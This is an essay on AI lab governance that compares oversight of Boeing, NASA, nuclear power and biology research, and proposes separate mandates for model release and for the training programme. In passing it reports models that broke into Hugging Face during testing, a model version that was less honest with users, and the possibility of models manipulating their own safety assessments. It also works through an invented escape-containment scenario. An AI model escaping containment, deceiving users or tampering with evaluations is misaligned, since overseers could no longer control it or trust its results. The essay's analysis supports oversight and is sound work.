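Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under this law, the FAA approves each company employee who carries out delegated work, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose details of safety-critical systems, including software that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew. The MAX 7 had to meet some of the law's requirements before the FAA approved it, and Boeing changed its flight-control software and pilot-alerting system.

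Congress also required a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The FAA convened the 24-member panel in early 2023, and it interviewed more than 250 people. The panel had not finished its report when the door plug blew out. In April 2024, more than three years after the law passed, the FAA issued rules requiring Boeing to have a safety management system, a structured way of finding and controlling hazards. AI labs would release several generations of frontier models in that time.

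Meanwhile, in 2019, the FAA had taken back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which it had delegated to Boeing. The Alaska Airlines jet was fairly new, so the FAA must have cleared it. The government's final check therefore failed to catch a mistake that workers had made earlier in the factory. This is a serious problem for proposals to have an official examine each AI model just before release, because an inspector's independence doesn't help if the evidence is no longer visible by the time of the inspection.

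In September 2025 the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all of them for the MAX and 787 aircraft, because eight months of data showed similar findings on production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. The agency said its inspectors could now concentrate on finding risks earlier in manufacturing.

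This was a sensible way to decide how much to trust a company's own reviewers. It provides good evidence about ordinary defects, which turn up often enough to count, but weak evidence about rare ones that both groups might miss. Labs release too few models to alternate like this, but they could have internal reviewers and an outside evaluator assess the same model separately, then compare their conclusions before release.

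### The limit on 737 production

On 24 January 2024 the FAA told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in MAX production or approve new production lines. This limited production to 38 aircraft a month, according to FlightGlobal. Michael Whitaker, then the agency's head, said the limit would stay until the FAA was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems.

A limit on output makes sense if haste causes defects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory builds 450 aircraft a year and one in every 1,000 has a dangerous hidden fault, an average of 0.45 a year. If management raises output by a third, to 600, and the rush doubles the fault rate, the number of dangerous aircraft nearly triples, to 1.2 a year. If the fault rate stayed the same, the limit would do much less good.

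In February 2024 Whitaker gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality system. An FAA audit had found that Boeing was breaking requirements on controlling its manufacturing processes, handling and storing parts, and controlling its products (FAA, 2024). Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May. It included better training, simpler procedures, closer supervision of suppliers and more internal audits. FAA leaders began meeting the company every week to review its progress.

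Boeing also had to choose performance indicators. Whitaker (2024) told Congress in *Implementation of Boeing’s Comprehensive Action Plan* that crossing set limits on these would trigger corrective action. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and talked directly to employees, so it didn't have to rely only on the figures Boeing supplied. An AI lab could publish similar indicators, such as how long its staff take to stop a training run after an alarm, along with the level of each at which it would halt training.

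Boeing has changed how it handles "travelled work", jobs finished after the aircraft has moved past the assigned place for that work on the assembly line. Travelled work was partly responsible for the door plug accident. Before 2024, each team decided for itself whether to hold an aircraft back. Boeing has since introduced common criteria for that decision and halved the amount of travelled work, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*. AI labs face a similar choice about whether to move a model to the next stage with a safety question still open.

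In October 2025, 21 months after imposing the limit, the FAA raised it from 38 to 42. The limit had made little direct difference for part of that time, because Boeing's output in 2024 was well below 38 (Fortune, 2025). It mattered more because it would prevent Boeing from rushing to make up for lost production once the company had recovered.

Boeing then tested its production system at 47 aircraft a month before the FAA's final review, according to AviationPros, and passed the review in May 2026. Accounts differ on whether a formal limit still exists. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as still capped at 42 a month when Boeing announced that it had passed. Air Data News, citing Reuters, reported that the FAA had already lifted the cap.

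By November 2026 Boeing had permission to build 737 MAXs faster than it could manage. It was still building about 42 a month and expected to reach 47 in early 2027, later than planned. Its chief executive is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

The FAA also still has to finish an audit of Boeing's new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA has added the 737 to the factory's production certificate, but that Boeing can't deliver aircraft from the line until the audit is complete. The MAX has had an approved design for more than nine years, but Boeing still can't build it wherever and as fast as it likes.

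### What each approval would be in an AI lab

Each of these approvals resembles a decision an AI lab makes during a model's life, though in most cases only loosely.

| Aviation | Nearest decision in an AI lab | Who makes it for a lab | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for a design | Release approval for a new model | The lab | The lab learns what it has built only after training it |
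| Production certificate for a factory | Approval of the lab's training, monitoring and security as a whole | The lab; outside evaluators can comment | A factory repeats one design, while a lab keeps making new ones |
| Airworthiness certificate for one aircraft | Check of a particular version with its tools and safeguards | The lab | Copies of a model are identical, but users can add to them |
| Operating certificate for an airline | Permission to run a model, including inside the lab | Mostly the lab | The lab is both the manufacturer and the first operator |
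| Airworthiness directive | Restriction or withdrawal of a model | The lab; the European Commission within the EU; Washington in June 2026, through export controls | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Limit on production | Limit on how fast the lab scales | The lab | The FAA limited copies of a known design |

The production certificate is the most useful of these for someone assigning the two mandates, because AI has no equivalent. METR's evaluators at Anthropic and the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord may examine much of what an FAA audit would cover, but they can't stop a lab that fails from training a model. If labs needed a similar certificate, a regulator could act on poor security or monitoring before a model was ready for review.

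The comparison is weakest where it depends on a design standard. The FAA has rules for airliners that engineers have refined over decades, and it writes special conditions for new design features. A regulator could try the same approach with AI by agreeing on the tests and pass marks for a training run before it starts. But special conditions work best when most of the aircraft is familiar and the new features are known. Frontier models have no settled standard for the familiar part, and the lab may not know which new abilities need a rule.

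Those abilities emerge in training, so a lab can't get a model's design approved before building it. Aircraft can also surprise their designers, as MCAS did, but engineers can usually calculate how far and how fast an aircraft will fly. Labs can't forecast a model's abilities nearly as well.

Small updates are a problem in both fields. The FAA treated the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, and its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. OpenAI's framework usually exempts minor updates from a new review. Yet GPT-6.1 Astra, whose version number suggested a modest revision, was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra. A lab that carries an old approval over to a new version should have to show which of the old evidence still applies.

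A model can also do harm before anyone applies to release it. Flight tests can kill people too, and the FAA authorises its own official tests in advance. But an aircraft in its hangar endangers few people, while the models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. The closest equivalent to a flight-test authorisation is the review OpenAI itself conducts before employees start using a model. A regulator that copied aviation's final certificates but not its control over testing would miss some of the times when a model is most dangerous.

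The FAA's production limit is also an imperfect parallel because it restricted how many copies of a known aircraft Boeing could make but left Boeing free to develop new ones. Copying software costs almost nothing, and the risk from scaling comes mainly from each new model being more capable than the last. An equivalent limit for AI would have to apply to something like the computing power used in a lab's largest training run.

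Competition also works differently. The FAA held Boeing back even though airlines could buy from Airbus instead. Passengers were no worse off if an airline did so, because Airbus has to meet comparable safety rules. The labs' argument against pausing alone is likewise much weaker if a rival has the same regulator or one with similar rules, but it remains serious if no such regulator can reach the rival.

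The FAA's steps were also small by the standards of AI. The increase from 38 to 42 was about 11 per cent, and the increase from 42 to 47 about 12 per cent. At 12 per cent a step, a tenfold increase in computing power would take about 20 steps. That would take nearly 12 years with seven months between steps, roughly the gap between Boeing's two increases. No lab would accept that schedule, and the danger may not justify it. A regulator could allow larger steps and still require the lab to show that its monitoring and security worked at the present scale before it moved to the next.

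It would also have to decide what counts as enough evidence. Whitaker said publicly that the FAA had to be satisfied, which was no more precise than OpenAI's promise of "sufficient" safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, while Boeing had to convince inspectors it didn't employ.

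## What spaceflight, nuclear power and biology show about stopping a programme

The FAA can ground an aircraft or limit a factory's output, but it has no say in whether a country should have airliners. In spaceflight, nuclear power and biology, people have had to decide whether a whole line of work should continue.

### Launch reviews and project reviews at NASA

NASA held a flight readiness review before each launch of the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the contractor that made a component briefed the NASA centre in charge of it, and the briefings then moved up through the Shuttle's managers in Houston to headquarters. Reviewers had to consider every unresolved problem and anything that had gone wrong on earlier flights.

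A key decision point concerns a whole project or programme. NASA introduced these points in 2007, after criticism from government auditors and other reviewers. A staff summary of the new rules, NASA's *7120.5D*, explains that they "force a conscious decision" about whether a project is ready for its next phase. Under the version NASA (2024) issued, an official called the Decision Authority makes that decision and sets the next phase's content, cost and schedule. For human spaceflight, this official is the agency's associate administrator. An independent board helps review the project's management, engineering, budget, other resources, handling of risk and fit with NASA's goals beforehand.

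A NASA project therefore can't move from planning to building just because nobody objected. No AI lab has published an equivalent for its next generation of models. But NASA's criteria mostly concern whether a project is ready and affordable, so a well-run project to build something too dangerous could meet most of them. NASA also introduced these decision points after losing two Shuttles, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped either flight.

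### How Challenger passed

Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol, the manufacturer, had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre warned of catastrophic failure and in 1979 called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the design. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into an O-ring that nobody had expected it to damage.

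NASA came to treat O-ring erosion as acceptable within limits. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA accepted the risk with a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but the gas damaged it too.

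Managers blamed a weak leak test, which they thought had missed a faulty seal, and kept trusting their analysis of the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other. To strengthen the test, NASA raised its pressure, knowing this could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. When the test used the highest pressure, 88 per cent of flights had damage or leakage at the nozzle joints.

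After the April failure, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to prevent launches until NASA had solved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed the final review panel, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Challenger flew next, without a recorded waiver, because staff had mistakenly listed the problem as closed.

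Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, one review received an 18-page analysis that identified low temperature as a danger, but headquarters got a single page that didn't mention temperature. The night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The rings had suffered damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when it launched on 28 January 1986. One joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

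The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return seemed to justify the next launch. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even if every flight had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, a run of 24 successes would have happened about one time in 20 (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05).

### How Columbia passed

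A fault in the foam insulation on the Shuttle's external fuel tank destroyed Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the design rules forbade the tank to shed debris because the tiles that protected the craft during re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Foam still came off on most flights. NASA repaired the tiles each time and gradually reclassified the strikes from a threat to the crew to a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance", and NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the term to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

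During a space shuttle launch in October 2002, a piece of foam about 12 inches long broke off the fuel tank and hit a booster. It came from a part of the tank that had shed foam on roughly one flight in ten. NASA had formally recorded every earlier loss it had noticed there as an anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers declined to record the loss as an anomaly. They asked for an explanation by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November, and later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight. They were under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

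Foam struck Columbia's wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. The manager leading the mission team looked up the reasoning for flying after the October strike and admitted in an email that it was "lousy". Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the craft was in danger without the evidence they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said this reversed the proper burden of proof. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

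Both accidents show the risk of relying on release approval. Reviewers considered one launch at a time and mostly asked whether the latest damage was within past experience. Each flight that survived its damage extended that experience, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. An AI lab's standard could loosen in the same way if the lab judges each model's bad behaviour against the previous model's.

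### Who may waive a safety requirement

The Columbia board considered recommending that NASA ground the Shuttle for good, but decided against it. It also doubted that better procedures would be enough, because the Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule and budget as well as its safety requirements and any exceptions to them. By 2003 NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the craft, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

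The board recommended an independent technical authority. Warwick, reporting on the recommendation, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would write the technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole Shuttle, and verify for itself that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

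An independent authority of this kind would have taken over the decisions that went wrong. Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint in 1985, and the Shuttle's managers could not have treated the foam loss in 2002 as less than an anomaly. Most AI labs are organised more like the old Shuttle programme. At OpenAI, for instance, the chief executive is responsible for both revenue and the final decision on a release.

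An independent safety office is not enough by itself. The Challenger commission called for one with direct authority, and NASA created an office at headquarters in 1986. But the office couldn't give orders to safety staff elsewhere, whose funding still came largely from the programmes they monitored. The Columbia board preferred the US Navy's approach to nuclear submarines, which separates the engineers who are responsible for the technical requirements from the managers who have to deliver on time. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident.

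The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force launches. About 2.9 per cent of those launches failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups may have used different rockets and carried different payloads.

The first shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster shed a large piece of foam in July 2005, and NASA stopped flying again. In June 2006 its chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed the next launch because part of the foam still needed a redesign. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the crew returned safely. The two officials did not block the launch, but Griffin had to overrule them openly and take responsibility for the risk, which nobody at his level had done before Challenger. The next year, NASA introduced rules that formalised the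 roles of technical authorities and the handling of dissent (NASA, 2007).

NASA also struggled to keep its promise to meet all the board's requirements before flying again, and softened some that proved difficult. A critique published by SpaceRef objected that when mandatory achievements become goals, "it sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory". It advised working out what was feasible before making promises. A lab announcing a pause would likewise do better to set modest conditions for resuming that it will enforce than demanding ones that it will later reinterpret.

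None of these reviewers ended the Shuttle programme. President George W. Bush announced in January 2004 that NASA would retire the Shuttle once it had finished assembling the International Space Station, and the last Shuttle flight landed in July 2011.

### Nuclear power: permission at each stage

Nuclear regulators give permission in stages, starting before anything dangerous is on the site. For decades, an American power company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and a separate operating licence to run it, so companies spent billions of dollars before they knew whether they could operate. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also offered a combined licence, which sets the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria in advance. The owner still can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the criteria. The NRC issued the licence for Unit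 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012 and made that finding in August 2022.

A hold point is a stage that a company can't pass without the regulator's consent. At Hinkley Point C in England, the Office for Nuclear Regulation licensed the site in 2012, but the builders needed further consent in 2018 before pouring concrete for the base of the first reactor. The regulator can also require its consent between stages of testing. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab would be a requirement for an outside official's consent before a large training run, or before staff start using the model.

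British operators must also keep an up-to-date safety case. They review it thoroughly about every ten years and must revise it if the plant changes or turns out to differ from what they assumed. At Hunterston B in Scotland, the safety case allowed up to 350 cracks in a reactor's graphite core. In 2018 inspectors found more than that in Reactor 3, which was already shut down for the inspection. The owner, EDF, couldn't restart the reactor until August 2020, when the regulator accepted a new safety case. The regulator then allowed only about six months of operation before the next decision.

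OpenAI applied part of this logic when its safety case failed in September 2026. But it decided for itself when to resume training, whereas at Hunterston the operator wrote the argument and someone else decided whether it was good enough.

Licensing bodies can slow national nuclear programmes. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. But legislatures and voters have made the decisions to end or limit them. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening the country's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, which was already complete. Parliament then banned nuclear power. The German parliament voted in 2011 to close every reactor, and the last three shut in April 2023.

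The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how separate the two kinds of decision can be. The NRC granted it a full operating licence in April 1989, but by then New York State had agreed with the owner to close it, largely because local officials believed they could not evacuate the area in an accident. The plant had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

This division makes sense because engineers can judge whether a reactor meets a standard, but whether a country should accept the risk also depends on the alternatives and on what its people value. Elected politicians have a better claim to make that choice, though they don't always know enough to make it well. They can also change their minds. Sweden's parliament decided in 1980 to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to allow new reactors.

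### Two pauses in biology

On 17 October 2014 the White House and the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a pause in funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two research teams had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had reported a series of accidents, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax.

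The government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was funding it. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which the agency had allowed to resume as exceptions.

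The pause was meant to give the government time to write a policy. The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, consulted an advisory board and held public meetings. In January 2017 the White House specified what kind of review would be enough to end the pause. The health department adopted such a review on 19 December, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. Under the new rules, a federal panel examined proposals for research expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The funding agency made the final decision, and the health department did not publish the panel members' names.

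The government resumed funding because it had a procedure for judging experiments, although it had not settled whether they were worth the risk. Supporters said the experiments helped the world prepare for pandemics. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, answered that they had done almost nothing for preparedness and could cause a pandemic by accident. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

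Four decades earlier, biologists had paused some of their own work without a government order. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared the technique might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment, those using genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those using DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

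As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with physical and biological barriers matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

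The moratorium was easy to keep because it covered only two types of experiment, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and everyone knew it would soon be reconsidered at a meeting. But the scientists had largely made the decision among themselves, and some of their neighbours objected. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. After several months of study, a citizens' panel recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions. The council accepted the recommendation in early 1977.

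A government can easily stop work that it funds, but funding gives it little control over AI labs, which raise most of their money from investors and customers. A voluntary pause like Asilomar doesn't require control over funding, but it depends on every capable laboratory agreeing.

### Were the hazards known and the rivals slow?

An AI developer might object that these fields offer little guidance. Engineers understood fire and radiation before they built rockets and reactors, whereas nobody can predict what a much stronger model will be able to do. NASA and the power companies could also tolerate delays, while an AI lab that stops for a few months may lose its lead.

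The people running these programmes only partly understood the hazards. The Challenger commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. NASA could not explain why foam came off one side of the tank but never, as far as its photographs showed, from the matching part on the other side. The danger from recombinant DNA was hypothetical when biologists paused. But these people did have a way to notice when they were wrong. For example, the ring that failed in April 1985 showed that Thiokol's limit on erosion was wrong. Even without a theory of its models, a lab can follow the rule that NASA broke, which is to stop when a result contradicts the safety argument and to resume only after someone outside the project accepts an explanation.

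The objection is stronger against copying the nuclear safety case in full. EDF could count cracks and calculate how a damaged core would behave. No AI lab has a comparable measure of alignment, so a regulator asked to approve a training run would have to rely much more on judgement. Hold points would still be useful for things inspectors can check, such as whether a model can reach the internet or staff can shut down a run quickly.

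Schedule pressure also arises without competition, which weakens the objection. In 2003 the Shuttle had no close rival for carrying astronauts to the space station on NASA's schedule, but its managers still rushed because they had promised to finish a section of the station by a certain date. An AI lab without rivals would still have launch dates and investors. So there is reason to take the power to grant waivers away from the people responsible for the schedule, whether or not labs are competing.

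Competition is a much better reason not to expect a long voluntary pause. Biologists in 1974 were competing for discoveries and patents, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium. But the biologists postponed only a few experiments for a matter of months, and they could continue the rest of their research. Their moratorium is a precedent for a joint, temporary stop to a specific kind of dangerous training, but it is weak evidence of whether companies would stop building stronger models, as some current proposals would require.

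The nuclear phase-outs are weak precedents for another reason. A country that closes its reactors can buy electricity or generate it some other way, and its neighbours' reactors don't become more capable as a result. If it stops AI development, though, others may gain an advantage it can't make up later. Whether to accept that risk is still a political choice, but a harder one than Austria faced.

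Legislatures are also slow. Austrians voted on their power station only after it was finished. California partly addressed this problem in 1976, when its legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. Lawmakers set the condition once and left a specialist body to decide whether it had been met. Nearly 50 years later the condition was still unmet, so the pause had in effect been a ban.

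## Writing the two mandates and checking that they work

A mandate gives a named person or body the authority to make a decision and sets rules for making it. A lab needs one mandate for release approval and another for the programme decision. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has rules that come close to separating the two. According to METR, G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't achieve the required protection against misuse, and must pause the model's further development if it can't achieve the required security. But both requirements concern a single model, so G42 would still need a rule for deciding whether to start the next one.

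### A checklist for both decisions

The table gives one workable set of answers. A lab could defend different numbers, but it should have an answer in every box.

| Question | Release approval | Programme decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | One named executive | A committee of directors with a named chair |
| What triggers it? | A plan to give outsiders a new model, or to give an existing one new tools or wider access | A plan to train with more than twice the computing power of the largest run so far, or to buy chips for such a run; a crossed threshold; a serious incident; six months since the last review |
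| What evidence must staff supply? | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards, and records of internal use | A forecast of the next model's abilities, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, the state of security and monitoring, and the case that the benefits justify the risk |
| Who can block it? | The head of safety review, or the board | The committee; the head of safety review can also stop a run until the committee votes |
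| What if nobody agrees? | The model stays unreleased | The run doesn't start, or stays stopped |
| How do reviewers record dissent? | In writing, before the decision, with a copy to the board | In writing, before the decision, with copies to the board and outside evaluators |
| What does the lab publish? | The decision, the main test results and the reviewers' recommendation, at release | The size of each approved run, its conditions, and every pause and restart, within 30 days |
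| What must the lab show before work resumes? | That it has fixed the fault and the model passes new tests for it | That it has explained the cause and met conditions set before the run, and that someone outside the project agrees |

The chief executive shouldn't have sole power to dismiss the head of safety review. The committee also needs the information, staff and independence that let a board use its formal powers.

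### One body or two, calendar or trigger

A single body could make both decisions, and a small lab may have no alternative. That body would know each model's history, and executives couldn't play one body off against another. But releases come up often and have launch dates, so they would take most of its time. People who had approved a billion-dollar training run would also have to admit a mistake to call the resulting model unsafe. Two owners who share one staff of analysts avoid most of these problems. Neither owner should be able to waive a technical requirement, for the reasons that led the Columbia investigators to recommend an independent technical authority.

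Either body could decide on internal deployment. Release reviewers know how to test a model, but the programme committee has to know how much of the lab's research the model will do. A sensible division is for the reviewers to run the tests and the committee to approve any use of the model to build its successor.

Some labs have tied assessments to both elapsed time and growth in compute or performance. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic did a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, whichever came first. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

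Using both a six-month calendar and a fourfold-compute trigger is better than using either alone. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the normal pace in Anthropic's own example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month review comes first. If progress becomes twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the fourfold increase takes less than four months, and the trigger comes first. At that pace, a lab with only the calendar would go through a ninefold increase between reviews. The trigger isn't enough by itself either, because it depends on measurements that may stop registering improvement, as some of Anthropic's tests did with Model 2.

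Deadlines can also produce hasty work. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late in order to improve them. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

A lab can also choose between numerical limits and judgement. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, a model was fit to deploy if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider can check both limits, but a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would meet the second. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument instead of a set score, because it can't yet specify in detail which tests will matter. It admits that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. A lab can also use both methods, with a numerical limit to start a review and judgement to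 decide the outcome.

The mandate should also cover missing evidence. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to halt development if its models scored above 50 per cent on a coding test before it had adequate tests for dangerous abilities. The European code of practice requires labs to define at least one measurable risk tier that the model hasn't yet reached. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, since the models could have manipulated the results. Reviewers should therefore know which evidence came from the model under review or closely related models.

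Executives will object to a rule that keeps work stopped when people disagree, because one stubborn reviewer could hold up the company. A lab could address this by letting a block on a release expire after 30 days unless the board renews it. Applying the same limit to a block on a training run that has gone wrong would be dangerous, because investigators may need longer than anyone expected.

Reviewers may be more candid if their names stay private. The lab can publish the vote and the main objection without identifying who raised it. Other employees also need a way to raise doubts. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a way to ask informally about possible violations of its policy, which may bring out worries that nobody would put in a formal complaint.

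Conditions for resuming are easiest to set honestly before a pause, when nobody is losing money. But a lab may not foresee the failure that causes the pause, so it should set minimum conditions in advance and let the committee add to them but not remove any. Microsoft promises to pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", which gives nobody a test to apply. Meta has a clear procedure. If a model appears to make a catastrophic attack possible, Meta pauses development, reduces the risk as far as it can, and investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds such barriers, it updates its framework and assesses the model again. Otherwise, development stays paused until Meta has adequate safeguards. This procedure lets Meta resume because of obstacles outside the model, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials, so someone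 other than the project team should check that those obstacles are real.

### An invented run, from funding to release

Imagine a lab called Larch that trained its last model in 20 days for $200 million. Its next run will use five times the computing power, which means 100 days and $1 billion. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Before Larch commits the money, its programme committee asks for a forecast. The committee worries most about a test in which models try to break out of a closed network. Larch has set a threshold of 50 per cent on this test, because a model that scores higher might escape the lab's present containment. Staff expect the new model to score 25 per cent on day 40, 35 per cent on day 70 and 52 per cent at the end. They plan to have stronger containment ready by day 90. The committee funds the run on condition that staff test the model on days 40 and 70, and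 stop if it crosses the threshold before the new containment is ready. It also sets three conditions for resuming after such a stop:

- Testers from outside the project make 300 varied attempts to get a model out of the new containment, and none succeeds.
- The automatic shutdown works in 60 drills out of 60.
- Staff explain why the forecast was wrong and make a new one. After five more days of training, the model's score must be within five points of it.

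If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 per cent. If none of the 60 drills fails, they can be equally confident that the true failure rate is below about 5 per cent.

On day 40 the model scores 27 per cent, and the run continues. On day 70 it scores 54 per cent, and staff stop the run that day. If the score rose steadily, the model crossed the threshold around day 65, a month earlier than expected.

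Larch finishes the new containment by day 90, but two of the 300 attempts to break it succeed, so the committee refuses to restart the run. Staff close the gaps, and the testers' next 300 attempts all fail. The shutdown works in drills, and training resumes on day 112. Five days later the score is 58 per cent against a forecast of 57, so the run continues and ends on day 142.

Staff then use the model inside the new containment for 60 days before the release review. The release reviewers study a different danger, misuse by customers. They find that one in 40 requests designed to trick the model into harmful work succeeds, while Larch's limit for general release is one in 100. The executive in charge of release approval allows 200 vetted customers to use the model and refuses general release until the safeguards improve. The successful containment tests don't justify general release, because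 customers will use the model outside the lab.

If Larch had required only release approval, it might still have tested the model on day 70, but nobody would have had to act on the result or require stronger containment. The run would have ended on day 100. The release reviewers would have examined the model on day 160, found the same weakness, and probably made the same decision about customers.

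The difference is in what happens inside the lab. Suppose a model above the threshold has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a damaging escape each day it spends in the old containment, and a 1 in 50,000 chance each day in the new containment.

| | Both mandates | Release approval alone |
|---|---|---|
| Days of training or use above the threshold, old containment | 5 | 95 |
| Days of training or use above the threshold, new containment | 90 | 0 |
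| Chance of a damaging escape before the release decision | About 0.3 per cent | About 1.9 per cent |
| Limited release | Day 202 | Day 160 |

Larch accepts a six-week delay to avoid most of the risk.

The example also shows a weakness in Larch's plan. By day 60 the model would have scored about 45 per cent, below the threshold but 13 points above the forecast. With more frequent tests and a rule requiring a review whenever a score exceeded its forecast by ten points, Larch could have stopped the run before the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic suggests in its current policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated AI research.

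The committee misjudged a fivefold increase, so it should allow only smaller ones, perhaps threefold, until Larch's forecasts improve. The FAA similarly limited 737 production while Boeing fixed its quality problems.

### How published frameworks score

No published framework comes close to full marks in the most detailed assessment so far, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores for each criterion range from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and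 two more checked the results for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best answer to every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. On governance the median was 20 per cent, but copying the best answers would have earned 75 per cent, the largest such gap in any group of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, but that companies could adopt governance methods other industries already use, which would leave a lab little excuse for a vague mandate.

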